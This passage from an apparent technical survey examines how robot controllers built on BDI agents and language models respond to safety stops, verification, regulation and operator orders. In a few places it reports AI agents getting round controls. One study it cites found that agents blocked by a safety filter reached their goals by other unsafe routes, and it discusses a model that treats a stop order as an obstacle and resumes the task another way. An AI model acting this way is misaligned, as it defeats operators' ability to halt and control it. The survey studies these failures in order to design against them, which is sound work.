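In the simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position, and the agent often had to stop it. Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot out of unsafe areas, but the agent still intervened several times. They take this as proof that the safety function is needed. The interventions do show that the agent caught mistakes by the navigation software, although better tuning might have removed more of them.

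In the laboratory, the real robot drove among cones and barrels. The researchers moved some of them from their mapped positions before the run and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped in every case. This is evidence that the messages get through on real hardware, which neither AJPF nor Dafny could show.

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, the robot's speeds or its final distances, so the reported tests don't show whether 5 cm is enough. It also describes how the simulated robot stopped before reaching the safety threshold, but the printed code reacts only once the distance has fallen below that threshold. Recording the speed when the agent intervened and the distance left after the robot stopped would resolve both points. Benjumea and colleagues plan a larger set of tests in which they deliberately insert faults.

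They also acknowledge that the proofs do not account for perception errors, delayed messages or motors that respond imperfectly, and that nobody has shown that the agent and the navigation software together make the whole system safe. A stopped robot may still be in danger. If it halts beside a strong radiation source, its electronics keep absorbing radiation, and somebody may have to go in and fetch it.

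### Why a stop should not depend on what it stops

If the program that drives the robot also stops it, one fault can both cause a dangerous movement and prevent the stop. Engineers therefore want the driving and stopping functions to fail for different reasons. A guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, describes this aim in its definition of redundancy, under which each of several alternatives must be able to perform the required function regardless of the state or failure of any other.

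A robot can be much more likely to hit something if its navigation software and safety function share a part. Suppose, using invented figures, that the navigation software makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours and the safety function misses one mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the robot hits something once in 100,000 hours. Now suppose that a faulty laser scanner causes one in ten of the navigation mistakes, and that the safety function uses the same scanner. The safety function will miss all of those mistakes, so the robot will hit something about once in 1,000 hours, even if the agent's program is perfect.

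In Safe-ROS, the agent and the navigation software share the scanner, the computer, the vehicle and some ROS modules. However, the agent runs outside ROS and is written in a different programming language, which reduces the chance that both contain the same bug. Benjumea and colleagues treat the sharing as a compromise for a prototype and want separate computers and sensors in a finished system.

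A second weakness, which more hardware would not fix, is that the robot stops only if a message arrives. If the Java program crashes, the network connection drops or the scanner stops sending data, the agent sends nothing and the interceptor keeps passing on commands. Instead, the safety function could send a "clear to move" message several times a second, and the interceptor could command zero velocity whenever the latest message was too old. Most failures would then stop the robot, but it would also stop unnecessarily more often, which is a problem in a place where nobody can walk over and restart it.

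The interceptor must also be the only route to the motors. In an ordinary ROS system, any module can send velocity commands, so one that sent them directly to the motors would bypass the stop.

The Scout Mini's hand-held remote control does bypass it. AgileX Robotics gives the remote priority over commands from a computer, so a person can take over even if all the ROS software has failed. This gives an operator the independent override she needs, as long as she is close enough to see what the robot is doing. However, the agent can't stop her from driving the robot into a wall. The manual tells users to check the emergency stop switches on both sides of the vehicle, but its labelled diagrams don't show any, so a buyer should confirm that the robot has them.

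### What the safety standards ask

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions. It covers the whole life of a function, from hazard analysis to maintenance, and grades functions into four safety integrity levels by how rarely they fail dangerously. A function needed no more than once a year must fail fewer than one in ten times it is needed to meet the lowest level, and fewer than one in 10,000 to meet the highest. For a function needed more often, the limits are on dangerous failures per hour, and the lowest level requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours.

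The Safe-ROS agent intervened several times in a short series of simulated missions, so the second scale would probably apply. Testing alone could not show that the agent meets even the lowest level. To be 95 per cent confident of a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, an engineer would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years of continuous operation. The standard therefore also relies on the design of the function, failure data for its parts and how engineers developed it. Formal proofs can add to this evidence, but Benjumea and colleagues note that the operating system and the software container they used are not certified to the standard.

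ISO 13850 covers a different function, the emergency stop, which a person starts with a single action, usually by pressing a red button. It must be available at all times and override every other function. The stop must hold until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. The standard allows the stop either to cut power to the motors at once or to brake under control and then cut it.

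Safe-ROS would not qualify as an emergency stop, because no person starts it and the motors keep their power. It commands zero velocity, so the robot can move again as soon as another command gets through. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop also supplements other protection rather than replacing it, so a robot like this one needs both an automatic stop for when nobody is watching and a button that a person can press when the automatic stop misses something.

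The newest of the three standards, IEEE 7009-2024, sets out principles for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Benjumea and colleagues say Safe-ROS is in line with it and mention that a working group is preparing a companion standard on how to intervene when such a system behaves abnormally. They don't check Safe-ROS against either standard clause by clause, so their paper isn't evidence of compliance.

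### The nuclear regulator's position

ONR has no separate rulebook for autonomous robots. It describes its approach to regulating AI as technology-neutral (ONR, 2024). The company that runs a site must show that its equipment is safe, whatever technology it uses, and must provide stronger evidence where a failure would be more serious. ONR expects companies to apply familiar ideas to AI, including defence in depth and "the use of an independent system". If conventional protection can control the risk, the company mainly has to show that a failure of the AI could not lead to harm.

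Safe-ROS fits this approach well in principle. If the independent stop worked, the burden of proof would move to it, and nobody would have to explain every decision of the navigation software. In its guide on computer-based safety systems, ONR asks for a "multi-legged" demonstration, meaning several separate lines of evidence that the system is adequate. Model checking, the Dafny proofs and physical tests could each supply one. Benjumea and colleagues add that site operators or regulators would first have to accept the verification tools.

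At the time of its 2024 policy, ONR knew of no use of AI for critical safety or security functions in the civil nuclear sector. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on trial discussions between regulators and companies, supports moving gradually from uses with little autonomy to uses with more. One of its examples resembles Safe-ROS. A machine-learning program picks out certain items of waste from camera images and is right about 80 per cent of the time. A separate gamma detector, which contains no AI, then checks the items' radioactivity. The detector corresponds to the verified agent in Safe-ROS, and it has its own sensor.

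The same report summarises ONR-commissioned research, which found that there is not yet a suitable way to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have serious consequences, but that companies can use AI in many applications if they combine it with other technology. ONR also sees signs that a suitable architecture may make an adequate safety case possible for some systems. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and its examples concern images of welds and waste rather than robots that move by themselves.

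### European law on machines and oversight

A manufacturer who sells such a robot in the European Union must follow the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Machines placed on the market before that date must meet the old directive, according to Baker McKenzie. The regulation lists autonomous mobile machinery among the new risks it addresses.

Its safety requirements call for emergency stop devices on most machines. For autonomous mobile machines, they also call for a supervisory function where relevant, which must let a person remotely receive information from the machine and stop it, start it, or send it to a safe position. Safe-ROS covers none of this, because its only trigger is a laser reading.

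Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or override their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or a similar control that halts them safely. A robot with AI in a safety component could have fallen under both laws. To prevent the overlap, the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports.

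The omnibus moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, which makes machinery law the main route for regulating AI inside a machine. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* calls this the larger of the omnibus's two changes to other laws. In *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, Intertek expects the European Commission to add the AI safety duties to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it issues under an existing law. Until the Commission issues them, a robot maker can't know exactly how much of Article 14 will return in another form. The January 2027 date has not changed.

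Article 14 might not have applied to the Safe-ROS agent in any case. The AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and a one-rule agent seems to fit that description. But machinery law covers the machine however its controller works. Neither EU law applies directly to a robot at an English site such as Sellafield. The Machinery Regulation does apply in Northern Ireland, and so does the amendment, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

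### Does one rule need a BDI language?

Benjumea and colleagues concede that a hardware cut-off could do what their agent does now. Ordinary software could too. Watanabe's *safety_limiter*, an existing ROS package, predicts the robot's motion and limits its velocity to avoid a collision. Because it accounts for motion, it deals with the problem that a fixed 5 cm threshold does not solve.

The agent also adds parts that can fail. A simple cut-off needs a sensor, a comparison and a switch. Safe-ROS puts a Java virtual machine, a language interpreter and a network connection between the comparison and the switch, and each adds delay. In return, the developers get a proof about the agent's rule, but that rule is short enough to check by reading in a minute. Errors are more likely in the Java and Python programs, for example in the distance calculation or the release of the stop.

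The case for a BDI language depends on the functions that Benjumea and colleagues want to add, such as sending the robot back to the door, which a cut-off can't do. Suppose the safety system had one rule for stopping near obstacles and another for leaving an area of high radiation. If a barrel blocks the way out, the robot can't obey both rules. Somebody has to decide whether it should wait, try another route or call for help, and the right choice may depend on the radiation level and the battery. Plan rules with guards make such choices readable, the log records which one the agent made, and AJPF can search for combinations that the programmer overlooked. The short path from written requirement to plan rule to verified property also helps an inspector who has to follow it.

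Other methods offer some of these advantages. An engineer could write the same choices as a state machine and check it with Spin or Uppaal, and Uppaal would also handle deadlines. GWENDOLEN's main advantage is that AJPF checks the program that runs on the robot, so nobody has to trust that a separate model matches it. Its disadvantages are that it has no clock and few users, which could be a problem for a nuclear site that has to maintain the software for decades.

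The more the safety function does, the harder it is to keep independent. To return the robot to the door, the agent must know where the robot is and find a way past obstacles, but the existing programs for both are part of the navigation system that the agent is supposed to supervise. Benjumea and colleagues suggest that a separate verified module could use waypoints stored inside the safety system. That would give the robot a second navigation system, which could also make dangerous mistakes. A more cautious design would leave the emergency stop and the 5 cm rule to simple hardware with its own sensor, and let the agent choose among the recovery actions. The hardware could then stop the robot during a recovery too.

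## Robots whose plans are learned or written by a language model

A prewritten plan relies on the robot's actions having the same effects as when the programmer wrote it. Those effects can change when wheels wear out, sand builds up on a route, or somebody stacks crates in a corridor. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues proposed a research programme at the University of Liverpool for agents that notice such changes and rewrite their own plans. Stringer and colleagues later carried out part of that programme, mostly at Manchester, by building the GWENDOLEN extension that repaired the patrolling robot's blocked route.

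### How the patrolling robot revises what it knows

The agent's description of each action covers what must be true beforehand and how the agent's beliefs should change afterwards. For the drive from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1, the description is

{at(0)} move(0, 1) {−at(0), +at(1)}

If its beliefs change in any other way, the agent logs a failure. The log has a fixed length, so rare failures spread over months never reach the threshold for revising the description. When recent failures do reach it, the agent chooses a new description as follows.

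1. It lists the failures of that action, oldest first, and gives them weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. It adds up the weights of failures that produced the same change.
3. It adopts the change with the highest total.

Suppose the threshold is four. The first two failed drives ended at waypoint 3, but after more sand piled up, the next two ended back at 0. "Ended at 3" scores 1 + 2 = 3 and "no change" scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the agent now describes `move(0, 1)` as changing nothing. A planning program then finds another route from 0 to 1, using `move(0, 3)` followed by `move(3, 1)`.

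The planner chooses the repair with the fewest actions, regardless of how long each action is. In one test, only one extra route was available, and the repaired patrol grew from four drives to six, passing waypoints 2 and 3 twice. The method also relies on accurate perception, since the agent would learn a false description from a faulty position sensor's data.

A repaired rule can remain in use after the original problem is gone. In the simpler case, every failed drive ended at waypoint 3, so the repaired rule orders `move(0, 1)` and then `move(3, 1)`. If somebody then clears the corridor, the first drive ends at 1 again, which now counts as a failure because the new description predicts 3. Stringer and colleagues expect the agent to reach the threshold again soon and restore the original description. However, their procedure replaces a failing action with one that achieves the result in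 its latest description, which is now getting from 0 to 3. The planner would choose `move(0, 3)`, and the robot would keep going the long way round even though the corridor is open. Keeping the programmer's rule and retrying it occasionally would avoid this.

The log also has no category for an operator's stop. Suppose an operator halts the robot between waypoints 0 and 1 on four rounds because people are working there. If the navigation software reports each halt as a finished drive that ended in the wrong place, the agent will log four failures, conclude that the route no longer works and add a detour to its plans. The drum robot made the same mistake for one delivery, but this robot would make it permanently. Software that learns from failures therefore has to exclude human interventions from its data.

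### What has to be verified again

The 2020 paper assumes that an agent must be verified again whenever its plans change, but expresses the hope that a partial check will sometimes be enough. The patrol example shows how one repair can have wider effects. Under the original four rules, the agent orders a drive only when it believes it is at the start of that route. The repaired rule contains two drives but tests the position only before the first. If that drive ends at waypoint 1 after all, the agent will order `move(3, 1)` from the wrong place.

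The property still holds for drives ordered by the three unchanged rules. AJPF would have to recheck properties that depend on the repaired rule or on the whole route, such as "the patrol eventually reaches waypoint 2" or "the robot never enters waypoint 3 while people are there". An engineer would also have to update the stand-in environment, because if it always reports that `move(0, 1)` ends at 1, AJPF will never explore the situation that made the repair necessary.

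A repair can also break a later step, because the planner replaces the failed action without checking how the change affects the rest of the plan. For example, a detour may leave open a door that must be shut before the next action can run.

Stringer and colleagues suggest that a robot with quiet periods could run verification then. Another option is to verify in advance, treating each action as any sequence of actions up to a certain length, with unknown effects. This would cover every later repair within that length, but they expect it to produce an unwieldy number of states and many extra plans for outcomes that can never happen.

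For some robots, even a perfect recheck would come too late, because the agent must fail several times before it learns anything, and one failure may destroy a drone. Stringer and colleagues accepted in 2020 that a controlled stop would be safest wherever learning from failure is unsafe.

### Where learning enters a BDI agent

In their October 2025 review, Agiollo and Omicini sort 98 papers by which part of a BDI agent uses machine learning. Many of the systems are not BDI programs, because they include any agent whose parts they can match to beliefs, goals or plans, including general language-model agents. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many BDI robots learn.

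Of the 98 papers, 81 concern belief representation, planning or both, and 50 use language models. The table gives the counts most relevant to robots and how each affects a proof about the agent's decisions. A paper can count in more than one row.

| Where learning enters | Papers | Consequence for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 8 | The proof still covers decisions, but the beliefs behind them may be wrong more often |
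| Revising beliefs | 7 | The same |
| Filtering intentions | 3 | The proof must allow for any choice the filter could make |
| Planning | 62, of which 51 create plans | It depends on whether the agent selects an existing plan or creates one |

Early work on plan selection used decision trees to estimate which prewritten plan was most likely to succeed. An engineer can verify such an agent without understanding the tree, by having the model checker try every applicable plan at each choice. If the robot never drives without clearance, whichever plan the agent picks, that result holds for any learned selector. Progress is harder to guarantee, since the selector might keep choosing a plan that fails.

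When a language model writes a plan during the mission, only the limits on what it may write can be checked beforehand. Agiollo and Omicini report that most such systems produce plans as ordinary text, which is hard to verify, and that only a few use a strict symbolic format. They name two from 2025, one by Schulz and Jander and one by Ciatto and colleagues. Agiollo and Omicini give no count of papers on safety or verification, but they call symbolic plan verification underdeveloped and ask for more work on the safety of generated plans.

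Two other designs from 2025 give the language model less freedom. Frering and colleagues and, separately, Gatti and colleagues use one to turn a person's words into goals for a BDI agent, which then uses symbolic rules to find its plans. A misheard request can still start the wrong plan but can't create a new one. In CoDrivingLLM, an automated driving system, a language model negotiates conflicts between vehicles' intentions and selects among ready-made functions that serve as plans. The review compares designs, not success rates, so it doesn't establish that either arrangement works better on a robot.

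Only 25 of the 98 papers describe agents that can update their models while running. Agents with fixed models are less able to adapt, but they run the same model that engineers tested.

### A mission and its specification, both written by language models

*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a planner for agricultural robots that accepts instructions in ordinary sentences, so farmers don't need to learn temporal logic. The planner also checks its own output. Its missions are in a format that a model checker can use, which addresses the difficulty that Agiollo and Omicini identify, although the planner isn't a BDI agent.

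1. One copy of the language model Claude Sonnet 4 turns the request into a mission, which is a structured list of tasks and conditions. Another copy turns the same request into a temporal logic formula without seeing the mission.
2. The system compares the number of tasks in each. The two copies share nothing else at this stage, because Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that even trivial information biased them.
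3. A program called Spot generates example runs that satisfy the formula. A different model, GPT-5, judges whether they match the request, and if they don't, Claude rewrites the formula.
4. Spin, the model checker from the aircraft study, tests whether every run of the mission satisfies the formula. If one doesn't, Claude rewrites the mission.

A person can take GPT-5's place in step 3, though nobody did in the experiments. One request tells the robot to go to the northernmost tree and measure the temperature, then to take a carbon dioxide reading if it is below 30°C and a thermal picture if it isn't. With X for "at the next step", the formula is

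north ∧ X( temperature ∧ X( (below 30 ∧ X CO₂) ∨ (¬below 30 ∧ X picture) ) )

Zuzuárregui and Carpin ran 14 missions five times each. They counted an attempt as successful if the models agreed, Spin verified the mission, and the result matched what the user wanted. They counted it as a conflict if GPT-5 rejected the formula or Spin rejected the mission.

| Type of request | Successful attempts | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
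|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as "less than 30°C" | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit, such as "low" | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts, and vague wording caused most of the failures. The perfect score for farmers' requests is less impressive because Zuzuárregui and Carpin selected those missions from about 50 to suit the robot's abilities, and none contained a condition. They ran everything in simulation.

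The check compares two interpretations of a sentence, so it can't detect a mistake that both share. One request was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings of each tree, one of each, or two taken between them. If both copies of Claude interpret it in the same wrong way, the mission satisfies the formula and Spin approves it. Two copies of one model are more likely to share a misinterpretation than two people who work separately. In the experiment, GPT-5 rejected the formula and Claude corrected it, but GPT-5 was given the same ambiguous words and only sample runs to judge by.

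One farmer's request seems to have passed in this way. He asked the robot to plant 300 feet of beans in a row, but his field measures about 285 by 275 feet, and the models had these dimensions. What appears to be the same request succeeded in all five attempts, although Zuzuárregui and Carpin warn that carrying it out would take the robot out of the field and possibly into danger.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin use a logic that leaves out "always", so that a finite run is enough to show that a mission satisfies its formula. The logic can still express "stay inside the field until the mission ends", though not "always stay inside the field". The larger obstacle is that the formula comes from the farmer's request, which left out the boundary. They conclude that such a system also needs constraints that apply to every mission. A person could write the boundary rule once, and a checker whose model of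 the mission included positions could then test each mission against it, regardless of what the language models had understood.

Translation into logic is a weak point more generally. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark on which language models translated requests into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the time. They warn that most of the field's main figures rest on one or two studies in narrow domains, so these percentages may not apply to farm missions.

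### How well language models plan

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026), Miró López-Feliu and colleagues published the most direct test of this ability. They wrote 50 planning tasks in plain language, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and moving hospital patients between beds. Each task had a hidden formal model that determined which actions were possible at each moment and whether any plan could succeed. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

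The language models worked either offline, reading the task and returning a complete plan, or online, acting one step at a time. Online models could inspect the situation at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt. The models made 1,200 offline attempts and 600 online ones, using six prompting methods and three agent designs.

| Model | Best result offline | Best result online | Unsolvable tasks recognised, all attempts |
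|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40% | 14 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 32.5% | 13 of 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25% | 12.5% | 1 of 90 |

All four models are well behind the frontier of October 2026. The researchers also chose models without training in extended reasoning, because the prompting methods being tested were designed for such models. A robot developer therefore can't infer from the percentages how often a current model would fail. The percentages are also imprecise, because there were 40 solvable tasks and each combination was run once. The 95 per cent interval for the best online result runs from 25 to 55 per cent.

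Every model did worse on the online tasks than on the offline ones, although the online tasks were never harder, because an online agent could always have worked out a full plan first and then carried it out. The agents inspected the situation before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and about two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare them to the bold agents in Kinny and Georgeff's Tileworld, which carried out their plans without stopping to reconsider.

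A GWENDOLEN agent takes in new percepts on every pass through its loop, whether or not its plans include a step to do so. A developer could similarly send a language model the current state before each decision, but the model's decision might still not take that state into account.

Adding a second model to review each proposed action didn't help. Impossible actions ended 66 per cent of attempts with this critic and 67 per cent without it. The critic received the same history as the first model and couldn't inspect the situation directly. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a program that tests each action against formal rules before the agent carries it out. That program would need an accurate model of the robot's surroundings, which is easier to provide for stacked blocks than for a waste store.

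### Giving up an impossible goal

Across all models and methods, the systems correctly identified a task as unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 per cent. More than half of the offline successes came from one task, in which a robot had no free gripper and so could never pick anything up. The systems declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

These systems seldom concluded that a goal was impossible. Online, about nine in ten of the cases they missed ended when the agent tried an impossible action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues relate this to the rule that a rational agent drops an intention once it believes the goal is impossible. A single-minded agent that never forms that belief behaves like a blindly committed one.

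Like robots that plan with a language model, classical BDI agents aren't good at proving that a goal is impossible. PRS gave up on a goal once it had tried every applicable plan. This test is crude, but it always ends because the plan library is finite. A language model can keep producing new plans, so a robot that uses one needs a limit from outside the model, such as a maximum number of attempts or a deadline, after which it stops and calls a person.

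Newer models may well recognise impossible tasks more often. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27 per cent of unsolvable block-stacking tasks. The two best planners in the 2026 test still missed most of the unsolvable tasks, so a developer would have to measure how often the particular model recognises them in the particular job.

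### What happens to an order to stop

The farm robot's language models finish running before it sets off, partly because farms often have no network connection. The robot then follows a fixed mission, and its developers can handle a stop order with ordinary code. The way override works changes much more when a language model chooses each action while the robot is moving.

A BDI agent responds to a stop order through a rule that an engineer can read and check. A controller run by a language model receives the order as text, along with the task, the instructions and the history so far. The model usually produces "stop" as its next action if training has made that response likely enough, but no rule guarantees it, and different wording or a longer history could change the result. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the model obeys.

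Testing gives much weaker assurance than proof. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot disobeys fewer than 1 in 10,000 stop orders, an engineer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to situations like those tested. The engineer would have to repeat the trials whenever the model or its instructions changed.

The trials would also have to include difficult cases, such as an order that arrives when the task is almost finished or one that seems to conflict with an earlier instruction. They should record what the robot does after the order, because a model that halts the wheels and then resumes the delivery by another route has treated the order as an obstacle, as the drum robot did.

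Filtering the model's actions can produce a similar effect. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions through software tools, in which a filter blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study and involved no robots, but it suggests that blocking one action is not enough when the goal remains and the model can look for another way to reach it.

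A designer can have the robot carry out an operator's order without passing it through the language model. A verified stop function like the one in Safe-ROS can set the robot's speed to zero regardless of the model's output. A BDI agent in a layer above the stop function can hold the goals and treat the model's output only as proposed plans made up of permitted actions. When an operator withdraws a goal, the agent drops it and stops requesting plans for it from the model.

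This arrangement makes it possible again to verify the response to a stop order, but it doesn't solve the problem of cleaning up. The abort procedure relies on clean-up steps written for each plan, and a plan written by a model has none unless the model wrote them too. If the model plans how to lift a drum but not how to put it down safely, the agent can abandon the goal on command and still be holding the drum. The programmer could instead write a clean-up for each permitted action, so that any plan that includes "lift" also has a tested way to lower the load.

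## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

None of the seven cases describes a robot in regular service or measures how quickly a robot stops when a person tells it to.

| Case | Agent's role | What its developers proved or measured | Main assumption | How a person stops it | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural Reasoning System | Runs errands; diagnoses Shuttle faults | Longest delay before the agent notices an event | Events arrive more slowly than the agent can match them with rules | Sends a message, which the plan rules may or may not obey | Real robot indoors; Shuttle work in simulation |
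| Abort and suspend procedure | Any agent with a task in progress | Traces from a prototype, one of them incorrect | Clean-up steps always succeed | Aborts or suspends the goal | Software only |
| Aircraft and road vehicles | Replaces the pilot; shares speed control with a driver | Every run obeys rules such as "no taxiing without clearance" | Percepts are true | Pilot: outside the verified system. Driver: pedals, through plan rules | Simulation |
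| Platoon | Joins, leaves and switches the automatic controls | Order of steps; time limits for manoeuvres | The radio works | Asks to leave, then waits for agreement and a wider gap | Simulator; outdoor rovers without drivers |
| Inspection rover | Runs the mission | The agent's program satisfies properties based on its contract | The other modules meet their contracts | No stop order in the published rules | Simulation |
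| Safe-ROS | Supervises the navigation software | If an obstacle is too close, the agent eventually believes it has stopped | Laser readings arrive and are correct | Hand-held remote, outside the agent | Simulation and laboratory |
| Learned or generated plans | Repairs its own patrol; in the farm study, language models write the mission | Share of patrols repaired and of missions that matched the request | Perception is accurate; the request is complete | No stop order tested | Simulation |

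### Who has authority

On Flakey, the inspection rover and the patrolling robot, the agent runs the whole mission. A proof about the agent's decisions would cover most of what the robot sets out to do, but those decisions depend on many percepts. The Shuttle system chose each procedure, but an astronaut operated every switch.

When the agent shares control with a driver, the programmer has to decide which of them prevails for each control. The cruise control passes on every order to brake but not every order to accelerate, and the platoon agent keeps control of the speed until the gap is wide enough. The published proofs for both vehicles establish limits on what the agent may do, but none shows that the driver eventually gets control when she asks for it.

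The Safe-ROS agent only supervises. It has a single rule, small enough that one property covers everything the agent decides, but that property does not cover whether the robot finishes its inspection.

### What it means to pursue a goal

The cases use three kinds of guarantee, and a robot that achieves nothing can satisfy any of them.

| Guarantee | Example | How a useless robot could satisfy it |
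|---|---|---|
| Persistence: the agent keeps a goal until a stated condition holds | A CAN agent restarts its program until it believes it has succeeded or failed | By trying forever |
| Order of steps: the agent acts only when a condition holds | The aircraft taxis only with clearance | By never moving |
| Eventual success: if certain assumptions hold, the agent eventually believes it has reached the goal | The satellite eventually holds its position | By wrongly believing that it has arrived |

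A guarantee about the order of steps is the easiest to combine with an operator's stop, because a stationary robot doesn't violate it. Eventual success is harder. "The patrol eventually reaches waypoint 2" is false in any run where the operator halts the robot for good, so an agent that satisfied it in every run would be one she could not stop. The engineer has to include the exception in the property:

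□( G at_2 → ◇( B at_2 ∨ B stop ) )

In words, if the agent has the goal of being at waypoint 2, it eventually believes either that it is there or that someone has ordered a stop. The published properties for the satellite, the search robot and the platoon have no exception for a stop order, so they apply only to runs in which nobody cancels the task.

### Where a human order enters

The cases differ in how they handle an order. In PRS and the cruise control, the order enters as a belief, and the plan rules determine what follows. The abort procedure responds to the order by withdrawing the goal and cleaning up. The platoon agent treats the order as a request for a handover, which also depends on the leader's reply. The Scout Mini's remote control bypasses the agent.

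A stop order that bypasses the agent is the least likely to fail when the agent fails, but an agent that is not informed of the stop may restart the robot, as in the drum example. A robot therefore needs a stop mechanism outside the agent, and the agent needs to receive a percept of the stop.

Frering and Steinbauer-Wagner, in *An Adaptable Multi-Robot Support System for Disaster Response*, describe a system that does both. A Jason agent assigns work to drones and ground vehicles. The developers tried versions of the system in three field tests, the first with firefighters in mountainous terrain. When an operator takes over a robot by remote control, the operator's commands can go straight to the robot to avoid delay. The management software also receives an event, suspends the robot's current actions, and resumes them when the operator has finished.

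In the simplified example program, the drone can fly a search that its operator has cancelled. The rule for cancelling a search applies only when that search is the drone's current task. If the drone is busy with something more urgent, a second search waits two seconds and tries again. Cancelling the waiting search triggers no rule, because it isn't yet the current task, so the drone flies it as soon as it is free. The program used in the field may handle this case.

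### Trade-offs

Extra plan rules prepare an agent for more situations but give the model checker more states to explore. Kamali and colleagues had to leave out the platoon's procedures for radio delays for this reason. In *Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots*, Izzo (2017) instead introduced the Limited Instruction Set Agent, which has a simpler structure than earlier BDI systems. A program automatically translates the agent's plans into a small model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. He demonstrated it on a simulated vessel that finds and disposes of sea mines. The agent's language is more limited, but checking is faster and PRISM can estimate how likely the mission is to succeed.

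The Tileworld experiments showed that the best balance between persistence and quick response depends on how fast the surroundings change. Parmoun and Esfandiari favour quick response in *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery*. Their robot, Hermes, is meant to carry mail through the tunnels of Carleton University in Ottawa, which it shares with students and staff. Its Jason program divides the work into layers, such as following a wall, handling an intersection and backing away from a collision. When a more important layer such as collision handling starts, it drops all the agent's other intentions.

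Hermes receives new percepts every 0.1 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-power computer, the average reasoning cycle took much less time than that. The rare longer cycles occurred when no plan applied, because Jason had to test every plan. The agent is therefore slowest in situations its programmer didn't foresee. Up to ten updates can wait in a queue during a slow cycle, so no information is lost, but an agent working through a full queue may be acting on percepts that are a second old.

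A programmer can speed up the agent's reasoning cycle by filtering out some of its percepts, but the filter must never remove an operator's stop command. Pantoja et al. (2016), in *ARGO*, cite simulations in which such filters improved performance significantly.

Whether a robot should clean up or stop immediately by default depends on what it could be holding or have left unfinished. A command to drop every intention would do little harm on Hermes, because the mail stays on board whatever the robot does next. The same command would leave the drum robot holding its load beside an open shield door.

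A person can read each plan rule but may not be able to tell which goal it serves. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. The goal is to keep the charge above some level, but the program usually contains only the reaction. They propose allowing reactive rules only inside the plan for a goal, and they have extended Jason and another language, ASTRA, to work this way.

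Their scheme makes programs easier to follow, but a stop order may not end every task. The agent passes each event to every intention separately, and only intentions with a matching rule respond. If the patrol plan contains a stop rule and a newer plan for sweeping the floor doesn't, the operator's order ends the patrol while the sweeping continues. Placing every task under one top-level goal that contains the stop rule would solve this.

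Neither style handles situations that nobody foresaw. Planners and language models can handle them, but the repaired patrol needed a new proof, and the language models in the planning test rarely detected that a task was impossible.

### The usual alternatives

Most robot engineers don't use BDI languages. The traditional choice is a finite state machine, which is always in one state from a fixed list, such as "patrolling" or "charging", and moves to another when a specified event occurs. State machines are simple for small tasks, but an operator's stop command needs a transition out of every state, so a machine with 20 states needs 20 stop transitions. If an engineer adds a state and forgets its stop transition, the robot ignores the command in that state. Hierarchical state machines reduce the risk by letting one transition cover a group of states.

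A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in order of priority. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) explains that a signal called a tick travels from the root towards the leaves at a set frequency, and each node that receives it returns "success", "failure" or "running". The two most important kinds of branching node are the sequence, which runs its children in order and fails if one of them fails, and the selector, which moves on to the next child only if the previous one fails.

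Behavior trees and state machines can each reproduce the other's behavior, according to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020). The survey compares a state machine's transitions to the GOTO statements of old programming languages, which could jump anywhere in a program. It compares a tree's branches to function calls, which always return to their caller. An engineer can therefore change one branch without tracing jumps from the rest of the program.

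An automated planner needs no prewritten plans. *A Python framework for programming autonomous robots using a declarative approach* (Fichera, Messina and colleagues, 2017) describes one such approach. The developer describes each action, as for the patrolling robot, and also gives it a cost, and the planner searches for the sequence that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. The search may take too long for an emergency. Engineers can also combine planners with BDI agents, as Stringer and colleagues did for the patrol. *A Multi-Robot Architecture for Continuous Planning and Execution using BDI Agents* (da Silva, Santos and colleagues) proposes such a combination for teams of robots.

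### One task, written both ways

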